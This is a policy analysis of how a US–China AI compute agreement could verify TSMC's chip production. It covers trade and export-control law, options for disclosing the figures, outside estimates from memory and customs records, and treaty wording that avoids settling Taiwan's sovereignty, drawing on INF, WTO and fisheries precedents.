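Washington and Taipei reached two agreements in early 2026 that strengthen American influence over TSMC. Under the 15 January deal, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taipei is to guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. In return, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. While companies are building chip plants in the United States, they may import chips equal to 2.5 times their planned American capacity without paying a separate national-security tariff. After construction, the limit is 1.5 times their new capacity.

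To apply those quotas, American customs will need to compare TSMC's imports with what its Arizona plants can make. If it measures both in wafers, it will need to know TSMC's yield to estimate how many wafers were used to make a shipment of finished chips. That would give American officials an ordinary trade reason to ask TSMC for one of its most closely held figures.

The second agreement, the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade of 12 February, deals with export controls. Law professor Ching-Fu Lin analyses it in QOSHE's *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*. Article 5.2 commits Taiwan to:

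- act against the diversion of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran;
- align its controls on semiconductors with the Foreign Direct Product Rule;
- extend its controls to intangible technology, such as know-how and software.

Taiwan must also consult Washington regularly about restricting business with companies on American blacklists. These provisions would make Taipei share responsibility for enforcing rules that TSMC has mostly followed as a company. The professor mentions no right for American officials to enter a fab, so monitoring would need a separate agreement.

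Two other clauses of the February agreement discourage sharing anything with Beijing. One bars Taiwan from cooperating with the four countries in AI research, and the other lets Washington end the agreement if Taiwan signs a new bilateral free-trade or digital trade agreement with any of them. A production report that Washington sends to Beijing should fall outside both. If Taipei sent the same report directly, opponents in either capital could argue that it fell under one of the clauses.

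The agreement still needed approval from Taiwan's legislature when QOSHE carried the analysis some weeks after the signing, and no vote approving it is known to have taken place by early December. Taipei has begun to prepare some of the promised controls anyway. Beijing would probably protest against a monitoring agreement, as it did against the January deal. Delay in Taipei is the more practical risk for Washington, since a monitoring agreement would probably need the same legislature's approval.

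### A test for chips on their way to China

American law already requires an outside laboratory to check some TSMC-made AI chips before they go to China. The rule, in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January, covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The Commerce Department now reviews licence applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming refusal, but only if the chips are exported from the United States. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to go to a laboratory in the United States before they are shipped to China, and an application to ship them directly from Taiwan still faces a presumption of refusal.

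The exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, which must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. The laboratory tests a representative sample from each batch and confirms that the chips perform no better than the licence application states. The chips must score below 21,000 on the department's measure of processing performance and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800 and has a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. The department can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

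The rule also caps the total processing performance of a given chip that an exporter may send to China at half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers for domestic use, it could send up to 500,000 to China. This is the closest American law comes to the kind of ratio a compute agreement might set.

However, the laboratory tests performance and does not count chips. The number shipped to American customers comes from the exporter, which has a commercial reason to overstate it because a larger figure allows more sales to China. The department says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the application by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The procedure does not cover TSMC's total output, its yield or chips that never enter the United States. To monitor use after export, the department relies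 largely on the buyer's description of its security and the exporter's list of remote users in China and certain other countries.

Beijing would also find it easier to trust the laboratory than a report from TSMC. Chinese buyers can test the chips they receive and would soon discover a false certificate, but they could not check a total for chips sent to Texas.

The testing policy appears to have remained in force after the tightening of 16 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary lists four changes, none of them to this policy. They concern Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion, the foundry presumption and the repeal of the Diffusion Rule. Bessent's remark about H200 licences after the Shenzhen summit also suggests that the policy still applies, although the procedure may rarely have been used because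 there have been so few Chinese orders.

### The Taiwan Relations Act and the Six Assurances

The administration would have to answer to Congress as well as to Taipei. The Taiwan Relations Act does not mention sharing information with Beijing, but several of its sections are relevant. Section 2 makes it American policy to maintain the capacity to resist force or coercion that would endanger "the security, or the social or economic system, of the people on Taiwan". Section 3 requires the president and Congress to decide on arms sales based solely on their judgment of Taiwan's needs. Under section 10, American agencies receive undertakings from a Taiwanese body that has the necessary authority under the laws in force on the island. An agreement in which Beijing granted Americans access to TSMC would be hard to reconcile with section 10, because American law recognises TECRO as the body that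 gives such undertakings.

The Six Assurances are promises that the Reagan administration gave Taipei in July 1982, shortly before it issued a communiqué with Beijing on arms sales. According to the cable that the State Department declassified in 2020, the United States:

1. had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales to Taiwan;
2. had not agreed to consult Beijing on those sales;
3. would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing;
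4. had not agreed to revise the Taiwan Relations Act;
5. had not altered its position on sovereignty over Taiwan;
6. would not press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing.

Opponents of US-only monitoring could say that it breaks Washington's 1982 promise not to mediate, because Washington would carry information from Taiwan to Beijing and bring Beijing's questions back. Defenders could reply that mediation in 1982 meant helping the two sides settle their dispute over the island, whereas here Washington would be reporting on chips it had agreed to count, and Taipei and Beijing would not be negotiating. The defenders have the better argument on the wording and history of the promise, although a long exchange of questions about particular fabs would weaken it.

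The promise not to press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing is a more serious obstacle. If Trump and Xi agreed on the terms of access and Washington then threatened Taipei with tariffs until it accepted them, Taiwan would be bound by a bargain with Beijing that it had no chance to shape. That is close to what the assurance was meant to prevent, even if Taipei formally dealt only with AIT and so, legally, had arguably not negotiated with Beijing. The objection would be much weaker if Taipei helped to write the terms and could refuse them.

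The promise not to consult Beijing on arms sales would matter only if those sales became linked to the monitoring. If Beijing accepted American figures in exchange for a further delay in the $14 billion arms package, critics would say with good reason that Washington had consulted Beijing on arms. The risk on sovereignty is that the report might list TSMC's output under the heading "China", which would look like a change in the American position.

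Another objection, discussed in Section 2, is that detailed production data could help Beijing plan a blockade. Defenders could answer that an agreement limiting AI would make everyone safer, including people in Taiwan, and that a national total would be of little use to a military planner. The objection and the reply can both be true, which is a reason to debate how detailed the data should be before debating whether to share any.

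A court would be unlikely to block the arrangement on any of these grounds. The act's statements of policy leave the president wide discretion. The assurances began as diplomatic promises, although Congress endorsed them in a non-binding resolution in 2016 and cited them in a 2018 law on policy towards Asia. Congress could still refuse to fund the monitors or ban sharing the data by law. A treaty with Beijing would also need the votes of two-thirds of the senators voting.

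Ordinary confidentiality law is more likely to stop an official from sending monitoring results to Beijing. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority. The Export Control Reform Act protects licensing information from public release unless the commerce secretary finds that release is in the national interest. Officials would therefore need an American law, or some other clear legal authority, to share such information with Beijing under a compute agreement.

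### What Taipei would want from the Americans

Taipei trusts Americans more than inspectors from Beijing, but TSMC has commercial reasons to be wary of American monitors. In August 2025 the US government bought about 10% of Intel, which wants to take business from TSMC, so the monitors would work for a part-owner of a competitor. Washington is also trying to move chip production to the United States. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reports that Washington aims to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic plants by the end of Trump's term, and that its forceful approach has reduced Taiwanese people's trust in it. TSMC's yield records would help Washington judge how much it still depended on Taiwan.

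Taipei could ask to approve each monitor by name and to bar monitors from working for Intel or other chipmakers for several years afterwards. It could keep the detailed records on computers in Taiwan, where monitors could read them but not copy them. Agreements on classified information commonly forbid the recipient to pass the information to a third country without the owner's consent. Taipei could insist on that rule, with a single exception for the agreed report.

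A right for Taipei to check the report before it went to Beijing would need careful wording. A right only to remove material outside the agreed format would let Taipei protect secrets without changing the results, but a veto over the whole report would let it hold up the US–China agreement whenever it was in a dispute with either government.

### How much detail could go to Beijing

The more Washington disclosed, the more Beijing could check, and the more Taipei and TSMC's customers would object:

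| What Washington sends | What Beijing could do with it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that output was within the limit | Accept it or reject it | Few in Taiwan, since it reveals almost nothing |
| A yearly total of AI processors | Compare it with market estimates | Large customers, if one of them dominates the total |
| Totals by performance class and country of destination | Compare shipments with chips declared in each country | Customers, whose rivals could work out their orders |
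| Output of each plant | Look for plants whose figures do not fit | Taipei, because the figures could help in choosing military targets |
| Yields and records for each customer | Rebuild much of the account | TSMC, its customers and Taipei |

Even a total can give away a customer's orders, because so few companies buy most of the chips. Statistical agencies have the same problem with industries that one or two firms dominate, and many of them use a test known as the p-percent rule. A total is unsafe to release if

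total − largest customer − second-largest customer < p% of the largest customer.

The left side is the number of chips that went to everyone else. If that number is small, the second-largest customer can closely estimate its rival's order by subtracting its own from the total.

Suppose TSMC made eight million AI processors in a year, of which its largest customer bought five million, its second-largest two million and the others one million. With p set at 10, the test requires the others to have bought at least 500,000, so Washington could release the total. If it also reported the fastest class separately, and the largest customer had bought 3 million of those, the second-largest 1.2 million and the others 100,000, that figure would fail because the others would need to have bought at least 300,000. The second-largest customer could estimate its rival's order to within 100,000 chips, or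 about 3%.

The report would go to Beijing, not to Nvidia's American rivals, but Washington would have to assume that Huawei might see it and that it might leak more widely. Monitors could merge classes until each total passed the test, or round the figures. They could also wait until TSMC and its customers had published their quarterly results, since early production figures could move share prices. Waiting would give Beijing less of the early warning that makes a fab count attractive. A three-month delay would still be tolerable for an annual limit, because chips take time to ship and install.

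Taipei and the customers would plausibly accept, at most, a half-yearly report in broad performance classes, with shipments by country where the totals pass the test. The monitors would withhold customers' names, plant-level figures and yields. Beijing could compare the report with chips it found elsewhere, but it would have to take the yield on trust.

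## Counting the chips outside Taiwan

If Beijing would have to take TSMC's yield on trust anyway, the two governments might decide not to inspect the fabs. TSMC makes AI processors with lithography machines from the Netherlands, joins most of them to memory from South Korea, and exports nearly all of them. Inspectors could estimate TSMC's output from figures collected in those two countries and in the countries that receive the processors. They would not need Taiwanese visas, and the agreement would not have to mention who governs Taiwan.

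The first US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, are a precedent for verification from outside. They relied on satellites and other outside observation because Moscow would not admit inspectors. Satellites could count missile silos, which are large and do not move, but not chips, so inspectors would depend on records of what went into Taiwan and what came out.

### Lithography machines and memory

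*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, reports that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. The survey cites this concentration, and ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, as a reason to think states could monitor production. But the suppliers' records would work better as a supplement to fab inspections than as a replacement.

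ASML's sales and service records would show how many machines TSMC had in Taiwan, so inspectors could set an upper bound on output without a visit. They would need the consent of the Dutch government, which already licenses exports of the machines. The records would be most useful for ruling out a secret factory. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that nobody can yet build a covert fab for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

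The same records would reveal much less about the AI chips made in known factories. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI processors, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and phone chips another 21%, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's October earnings call. But the first category also includes ordinary server processors and networking chips. TSMC can also move equipment between products. In *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company was converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. Logs from the machines would show how heavily TSMC used them, but taking those logs out of Taiwan would probably require authorisation under the National Security Act, and so, again, Taipei's consent.

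Memory sales are a better guide, because most AI processors share a package with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which phones and laptops do not use. The memory makers know how many stacks they sold and to whom, so inspectors could estimate the number of processors by dividing the stacks sold by the number in each processor. Seoul could authorise checks on SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the world's supply. Micron is American but makes some of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan, so inspectors would have to accept the records at its American headquarters or ask Taipei to let them into its plants there.

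The number of stacks per processor is the main difficulty. Nvidia's H200 has six and its B200 has eight, and the average will change as packages get bigger. TSMC already makes packages five times as big as the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing versions nine and 14 times as big as that area, Wallstreetcn reported.

Inspectors would also have to follow memory to packaging plants worldwide. In the Sophgo case, TSMC supplied bare dies and someone else added the memory, so a count of memory stacks sent to Taiwan would have missed those dies. A worldwide count might have caught them, unless the memory came from an old stockpile or a Chinese maker. No count of memory stacks would detect processors that use a different kind of memory, such as the plate-sized chips TSMC makes for the American company Cerebras.

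### Imports and data centres

Customs officers could count processors on arrival. Nobody disputes a government's authority over its own ports, so the United States could supply its own figures, and Mexico could supply those for its server factories. American customs will need some of this information anyway to apply the tariff quotas in the January trade deal, and some chips for China already pass through American laboratories under the H200 testing rule.

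Ordinary customs records are too crude to count the chips. Tariff codes group AI processors with many other chips, and a rack containing 72 processors may appear on a form as one machine. A processor can also cross two borders, first as a component shipped to Mexico and then inside a server shipped to Texas. Customs would count it twice unless officers recorded serial numbers. Import figures would leave out processors that stay in Taiwan's own data centres and any that smugglers declared as something else.

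Inspectors could count the chips in data centres and then rely on the cameras or location-reporting hardware that Scher and Thiergart propose. A chip with such hardware would show its approximate location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server that sent the signal. Each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place.

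The United States and China could each consent to checks on their own territory, but both have companies that rent computing power abroad, so the agreement would also need the consent of the governments hosting it. For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would add mandatory reporting, monitoring of electricity consumption and tips from whistleblowers.

TSMC does some checking of this kind for commercial reasons. Wei said in July that the company was looking at its customers' data centres, including their locations and racks, to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to check construction and power supplies at American sites. Customers have good reason to welcome these visits because they want TSMC to allocate them more chips, but they would have less reason to show an arms-control inspector everything they owned.

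Data centre counts have a more basic limitation. Inspectors need to know TSMC's output so that they can check whether chips are missing from the data centres. If they estimated output by adding up the chips they had found, the two figures would always agree and no chips would appear to be missing. Import records have the same weakness when smugglers avoid customs. An outside count therefore needs an independent estimate of production, and memory is the best available source for one.

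### A worked estimate

All the figures in this example are invented. In one year, memory makers send 80 million stacks to packaging plants in Taiwan, and an AI processor carries eight stacks on average:

80 million stacks ÷ 8 stacks per processor = 10 million processors

Inspectors give this estimate a 10% margin of error, because the average may be slightly wrong and the packaging plants spoil some stacks and store others. Customs officers and data centre inspectors abroad find 9.5 million new processors from Taiwan, plus or minus 500,000. For simplicity, this example assumes that Taiwan keeps none for itself.

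| | Best estimate | Error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors made, from memory | 10.0 million | ±1.0 million | 9.0 to 11.0 million |
| Processors received abroad | 9.5 million | ±0.5 million | 9.0 to 10.0 million |
| Gap | 0.5 million | ±1.1 million | −0.6 to 1.6 million |

The error on the gap is smaller than the sum of the other two errors because independent errors partly cancel. Statisticians square the errors, add the squares and take the square root: √(1.0² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.1.

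The best estimate is that 500,000 processors are missing, but the true number could be anything from none to about 1.6 million. Inspectors could not accuse anyone on that evidence. But 500,000 processors would be enough for 100 sites of 5,000 each, the size that concerned Scher and Thiergart. If inspectors raised an alarm only when the gap exceeded 1.1 million, someone who diverted exactly 1.1 million processors would have a 50% chance of escaping notice.

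If TSMC's customers declared how many processors of each model they had bought, inspectors could calculate the average number of stacks more accurately. Cutting the error on the memory estimate to 3% would reduce the error on the gap to about 600,000. But the customers might be the ones hiding chips, so inspectors could not simply trust their declarations. Inspectors would need both estimates to be accurate to about 0.4% to detect the 60,000 chips that a false yield concealed in the first section's example. Only records from inside the fabs and packaging plants are likely to be that accurate.

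Growth in production adds a further error. TSMC expected its revenue to rise by about 44% in 2026. If production of AI processors grew at that rate, it would increase by about 3% a month. If processors then reached customers a month later than inspectors had assumed, arrivals for the year would fall about 3% short of production even if nobody had cheated. In this example, the gap would be 300,000 chips.

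### What TSMC makes in Arizona

Inspectors could count chips at TSMC's plants abroad, with the host government's permission. The most important of these plants are in Phoenix, Arizona. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment there by $100 billion, to $265 billion. Trump put the figure at $365 billion when the company broke ground on its fifth fab there on 4 December, but TSMC said the total had not changed, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

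TSMC says it plans six fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona, with several more plants to follow. Only the first fab was producing chips in volume in December 2026. It makes more than 100 million chips a year for Apple and also supplies other customers, so its total output is a poor guide to how many AI processors it makes.

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for equipment, and *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (Phoenix Business Journal, 2026) gives the target for TSMC's own packaging. Manufacturing Dive reported the timetable of Amkor, an American packaging company that will work with TSMC for customers including Apple and Nvidia.

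| Arizona plant | Process or work | Status and stated plans |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 (4-nanometre class) | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 (3-nanometre class) | Equipment going in from late 2026; volume production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 (2-nanometre class and finer) | Equipment from September 2027; volume production by the end of the decade |
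| Fourth fab | Not announced | Early construction in 2026; no production date |
| Fifth fab | Not announced | Groundbreaking in December 2026; no production date |
| TSMC's first packaging plant | Joining processors to memory, and stacking dies | Early construction in 2026; in operation before 2029 |
| Amkor's packaging plant | Packaging and testing | Construction finished in mid-2027; production from early 2028 |

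Arizona could also help inspectors estimate production in Taiwan. The first fab's yields are comparable to those of TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. With Washington's permission, inspectors could measure the yield of a particular chip in Phoenix and apply it to the same chip made in Taiwan. Beijing could then check the figure that Taipei and TSMC would be least willing to disclose. This would work only for processes that both places use, and Arizona gets each new process years after Taiwan.

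Until packaging starts in Arizona, inspectors would have to subtract dies made there from their count of the processors that Taiwan packages and exports. Otherwise, they would count Arizona's production as Taiwan's.

### When most AI chips could come from elsewhere

TSMC has given no date by which most AI chips could be made and packaged outside Taiwan, but its plans suggest the 2030s at the earliest. The City of Phoenix reports that Arizona will have around 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips once it finishes its announced fabs. TSMC gave the same figure in 2025, before its latest expansion, so the eventual share might be higher. But even under the earlier, smaller plan, construction extended beyond 2030, and in July Wei declined to give a firm schedule for the additional plants.

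With a 30% share of TSMC's most advanced capacity, Arizona could still produce most of the AI processors if it made nothing else and AI processors used less than 60% of TSMC's total. But Apple already uses the Phoenix plant, and AMD plans to make ordinary server processors there. Customers would have to move phone and server chips back to Taiwan to make room, whereas American policy is to bring more of that work to the United States.

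TSMC is also expanding quickly at home. Wallstreetcn reported that it plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. One of the plants abroad, in Japan, is due to start making 3-nanometre chips in 2028. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes Chiayi county, in southern Taiwan, as becoming one of the world's largest bases for chip packaging. Samsung and Intel, which both want more orders for advanced chips, could speed up the shift away from Taiwan. Wei has welcomed competing packaging methods because TSMC cannot meet demand.

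Even if most AI chips came from elsewhere, Taiwan would probably still make the newest ones first. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips there in late 2025 and expects to make them in Arizona only by the end of the decade. Its next process, A14, is due in 2028, with no date for Arizona. An agreement meant to limit the most powerful AI systems would therefore depend on an estimate made from outside Taiwan for the processors that mattered most.

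### If inspectors enter Chinese fabs but not Taiwanese ones

Beijing could object that the arrangement was one-sided, since inspectors would examine records inside Chinese fabs while TSMC's fabs in Taiwan stayed closed to them. Inspectors might know China's output to within 1% and TSMC's only to within 10%.

Washington could respond by offering matching outside checks, with no inspectors in either side's fabs. That would address the complaint about unequal treatment, and Beijing would not have to show Americans how Huawei makes chips without the best foreign equipment. But the method would work badly on the mainland. China's advanced fabs use older lithography machines that also print many other kinds of chip. Chinese companies are developing their own high-bandwidth memory, so foreign suppliers' figures would be incomplete, and chips that stay in China never pass through a foreign port.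 Washington could then complain that equal rules gave Beijing more information than Washington.

This is less serious because China's industry is the smaller of the two. If China made one million AI processors a year, an 11% error would hide 110,000 of them, a tenth of what the same percentage would hide in the worked example. Washington could reasonably accept a rougher estimate for China, at least until Chinese production grew.

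The two governments could also trade inspections on undisputed territory. Chinese inspectors would visit TSMC's site in Phoenix, American inspectors would visit fabs on the mainland, and both sides would estimate Taiwan's output from outside. In 2026 this would have been a poor trade for Beijing, because its inspectors would have seen only one working TSMC fab and no advanced packaging. It would become more attractive as TSMC expanded in Arizona.

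Taipei would avoid inspectors and keep TSMC's yield records private, but it would lose the influence that comes from controlling inspectors' access. It could not stop Seoul from counting memory chips or Washington from sharing import figures with Beijing. Once Taipei requires export permits for AI servers and advanced chips, it could still make the estimate more accurate by publishing the totals, without admitting an inspector or signing anything with Beijing.

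## Can an agreement be worded without settling who owns Taiwan?

Measuring TSMC's output more accurately than outsiders can estimate it requires records from inside its fabs, so some document has to state why inspectors may see them. Diplomats have long used status-neutral wording, which lets each side act without accepting another's view of Taiwan's sovereignty, and Beijing has agreed to some of it.

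### What treaty law assumes

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted at a UN conference in 1969, sets out the general rules for treaties (FCDO, 1980). These rules rest on the assumption that everyone knows which places belong to which state.

Under Article 29, a treaty binds each party "in respect of its entire territory" unless the parties show a different intention. If the United States and China each promised to admit inspectors to every advanced fab in its territory, without defining that territory, they would sign the same text but disagree about which fabs it covered. Beijing would read its promise as covering Hsinchu, where it could not admit inspectors. Washington would read China's promise as covering the mainland and would take no position on whether it covered Taiwan.

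Under Articles 34 to 36 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a "third State", meaning one that is not a party to it, without that state's consent. The state must accept an obligation expressly and in writing, but its assent to a right is presumed. If Taiwan is a state, a US–China treaty cannot oblige it to open a fab until Taipei accepts in writing. If Taiwan is part of China, it is not a third state and Beijing's consent is enough. Inviting Taipei to accept under Article 35 would therefore imply that Taiwan is a state, while relying on Beijing's consent under Article 29 would imply that it is part of China.

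The parties can avoid both results, because Article 29 lets them define where a treaty applies. They could also give Taipei some protection without asking it to sign, for example by letting "the authorities responsible for the site" object to an inspector. That right would come from the treaty's text, so nobody would have to decide whether Article 36 applies to Taiwan.

Taipei's promises can also have legal force without settling whether Taiwan is a state. Hsieh, a law professor in Singapore, explains in *Talking Points* that the convention allows for agreements with subjects of international law other than states, and that signing a treaty implies recognition only if the government clearly intends it. A government that says it is keeping to its one-China policy can therefore sign extensive agreements with Taipei without recognising it. Courts have differed on Taiwan's status, however. Hsieh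 contrasts Singapore's Court of Appeal, which found no intent to recognise Taiwan in a bilateral agreement, with a Canadian court that found Taiwan met the criteria for statehood.

Taipei signed the convention in the name of "China" on 27 April 1970, according to the United Nations' official record of who has joined, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). When Beijing joined in 1997, it declared that signature "illegal and therefore null and void". It had made a similar declaration in 1979 about Taipei's signature on a convention on consuls, according to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Consular Relations* (1979). The United States signed the convention on treaties in 1970 but never ratified it, although American governments accept most of its rules as customary law.

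### Territory, jurisdiction and control

Arms-control treaties often define a state's duties by its "territory", its "jurisdiction" or the places under its "control". For most states these largely coincide at home. For Taiwan they do not, as the likely readings of a Chinese promise to admit inspectors show:

| China admits inspectors to fabs... | Beijing's likely reading | Taipei's likely reading | Washington's likely reading |
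|---|---|---|---|
| "in its territory" | The mainland and Taiwan | The mainland | The mainland, with no position on Taiwan |
| "under its jurisdiction" | The mainland and, in law, Taiwan | The mainland | The mainland |
| "under its control" | The mainland, in practice | The mainland | The mainland |

The word "jurisdiction" also creates a problem for the United States. Washington applies its export rules to TSMC's advanced chips wherever TSMC makes them, so Beijing could argue that the fabs in Hsinchu are already under American jurisdiction and that Washington has promised to open them to inspection.

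The word "control" covers the same fabs on every reading. Beijing might still dislike a text that draws attention to what it does not control, but it has accepted milder wording before. Its 1984 income tax treaty with the United States defines China, geographically, as PRC territory where Chinese tax law is in force. This left Beijing's claim to Taiwan intact without requiring anyone to collect Chinese tax there. A compute agreement could similarly apply to the area where each party enforces its customs law. That would settle which fabs China had to open, but neither party's promises would cover TSMC's plants in Taiwan, so the agreement would need another way to reach them.

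### How Europe admitted Soviet inspectors

Washington and Moscow faced a similar gap in 1987. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States kept many of these missiles in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, none of which was a party to the treaty. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, Moscow had wanted a multilateral treaty that would also bind West Germany, but Washington insisted on a bilateral one. The host countries therefore had to consent to inspections in separate documents.

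The five hosts signed an agreement with the United States on 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty. According to the text in the US Department of Defense's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, they agreed to "facilitate" American obligations on their territories but accepted only the treaty duties they expressly took on. The United States remained "fully responsible towards the Soviet Union". Each state kept its "sovereign authority" to enforce its laws on people entering its jurisdiction, except where it had agreed otherwise.

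The hosts also had 15 days to object to a proposed inspector who had a criminal record or had been expelled before. They could examine the inspectors' equipment, choose the route to the site and ask for a briefing afterwards. Washington promised to get the hosts' consent before proposing or accepting any change to the inspection rules that directly affected them.

Moscow then dealt with the host countries directly. In the FCDO's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1991), London offered the inspection rights in return for a Soviet promise to comply strictly with the rules on British soil. The notes did not affect the "exclusive obligations" that the two superpowers owed each other. Belgium exchanged notes with Moscow in February 1988 and submitted them to parliament with the American agreement, according to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (1988). The British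 government told parliament that its agreement and notes were both international treaties, according to Hansard (1988).

This arrangement worked. Richter reports that Soviet teams began inspecting in Europe on 4 July 1988, at two bases in West Germany. By the end of August they had carried out 31 inspections of American sites in the United States and Europe, while American teams had inspected Soviet sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The results largely confirmed the figures the two sides had exchanged. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

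Washington and Taipei could copy much of the American agreement with the hosts. AIT and TECRO could sign a version that gave Taipei the same rights over inspectors and over later changes to the rules, while Washington alone answered to Beijing. They could not copy the notes that Moscow exchanged directly with the hosts, because Beijing would not exchange notes with Taipei. Moscow needed the notes because its own officers were entering Britain and Belgium. If only Americans or private auditors entered TSMC's fabs, Beijing would have no inspectors in Taiwan whose conduct it had to answer for, so it would not need such notes.

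The other difference is that the United States owned the missiles but does not own TSMC's fabs or the chips in them. Washington could therefore promise Moscow that inspectors would see the missiles. For TSMC, it could take responsibility for supplying accurate figures, but it could promise access to the fabs only as far as Taipei had already agreed.

### Names that Beijing accepted

Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO) as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", the name used in the WTO's *Accession of the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu* (2001). The name lists the islands that Taipei governs and describes them as a customs territory. Taipei first used it in January 1990, when it applied to join the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). GATT's rules allowed a customs territory to join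 if it had full autonomy in its external commercial relations. According to the trade news bulletin SUNS (1990), Taipei claimed this autonomy in its letter.

Despite the modest name, Beijing first objected that Taiwan's entry would violate Chinese sovereignty, then argued about what Taiwan should be called, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). It eventually went along with the application, apparently hoping that Western governments' eagerness to admit Taiwan would help China get in first.

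SUNS's *GATT Council Establishes Working Party on Accession of "Chinese Taipeh"* (1992) summarises how the council would handle Taiwan's application, as its chairman announced in September 1992. The council would adopt the PRC's terms of entry before Taiwan's. Taiwan's delegates would have the same standing as those of Hong Kong and Macao, and that standing would have no implications for sovereignty. The chairman said these arrangements met Beijing's concerns. WTO ministers approved China's membership on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan's the next day.

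The formula has worked well. Taiwan has the rights of an ordinary member and has won trade cases against the European Union and Canada. New Zealand and Singapore used the same long name in their 2013 trade agreements with Taiwan, and Hsieh cites a former Taiwanese foreign minister's memoir that describes China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, as implicitly endorsing Singapore's agreement. But the wording has not made later agreements acceptable to Beijing. Hsieh judges that Beijing tolerates no agreement with Taipei under Lai or his predecessor, Tsai Ing-wen.

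Taiwan joined APEC as "Chinese Taipei" in November 1991, alongside the PRC and Hong Kong, according to the International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*. The name can be translated into Chinese in two ways. Taiwan uses a word for "Chinese" that suggests culture and ancestry, while Chinese state media have sometimes used the word for China as a country.

When China hosts APEC, Beijing has more say over who comes. In 2001 it rejected the former vice-president whom Taipei had chosen as its envoy to the leaders' meeting in Shanghai, and Taiwan stayed away. In 2026 Stan Shih and a National Security Council official attended in Shenzhen. Taiwan was entitled to take part as "Chinese Taipei" in both years, but its attendance depended on whether Beijing accepted the individual it sent. Negotiators who use that name in a chip agreement should therefore settle who can reject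 an inspector, and on what grounds.

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, which manages most of the world's tuna catch, is a closer model for a chip agreement. Taiwan has one of the largest tuna fleets in the region, and catch limits that excluded it would achieve little. The commission's founding convention, adopted in 2000, therefore allows a "fishing entity" to deliver a written instrument agreeing to be "bound by the regime established by this Convention". The entity accepts the rules without becoming a party to the treaty. It can take part in the commission's decisions, and disputes involving it can go to binding arbitration. Beijing joined in 2004, after these provisions were written.

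The commission also has rules for boarding and inspecting fishing boats on the high seas. They apply automatically between the states that are parties, but between a state and a fishing entity only if the state notifies the commission that it wants them to. Beijing is not known to have done so. Unless it has, the rules give neither Chinese nor Taiwanese officers the right to board the other side's boats, though American officers can inspect boats from both. Beijing thus accepted Taipei's promise to obey shared rules without accepting direct inspection between the two sides.

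A chip treaty could create a "producing entity" on this model. Taipei would deliver a written promise to a depositary acceptable to both sides, and inspectors from third countries would carry out the inspections. Beijing might still refuse, because the inspections would take place in factories on the island instead of on boats on the open sea.

### Formulas that Beijing did not negotiate

Washington and Taipei have gone further when Beijing had no part in the drafting. In January 2014 the White House sent Congress a nuclear cooperation agreement between AIT and TECRO. It defines the parties as the two offices, each acting "on behalf of the authorities it represents". It bans uranium enrichment, reprocessing of spent fuel and certain other activities in "the territory of the authorities represented by TECRO". The agreement therefore places binding limits on nuclear activities in Taiwan without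 naming a state there. It uses the words "Republic of China" only in the titles of agreements signed in the 1970s.

Hsieh describes a similar device in the 2023 trade agreement, which defines Taiwan's territory by what its representative office represents. The drafters avoided listing islands, a sensitive point in the US–ROC defence treaty of the 1950s. That treaty covered Taiwan and Penghu but left out Kinmen and Matsu, close to the mainland coast. Hsieh adds that other governments often write "authorities" instead of "state", or "arrangement" instead of "treaty".

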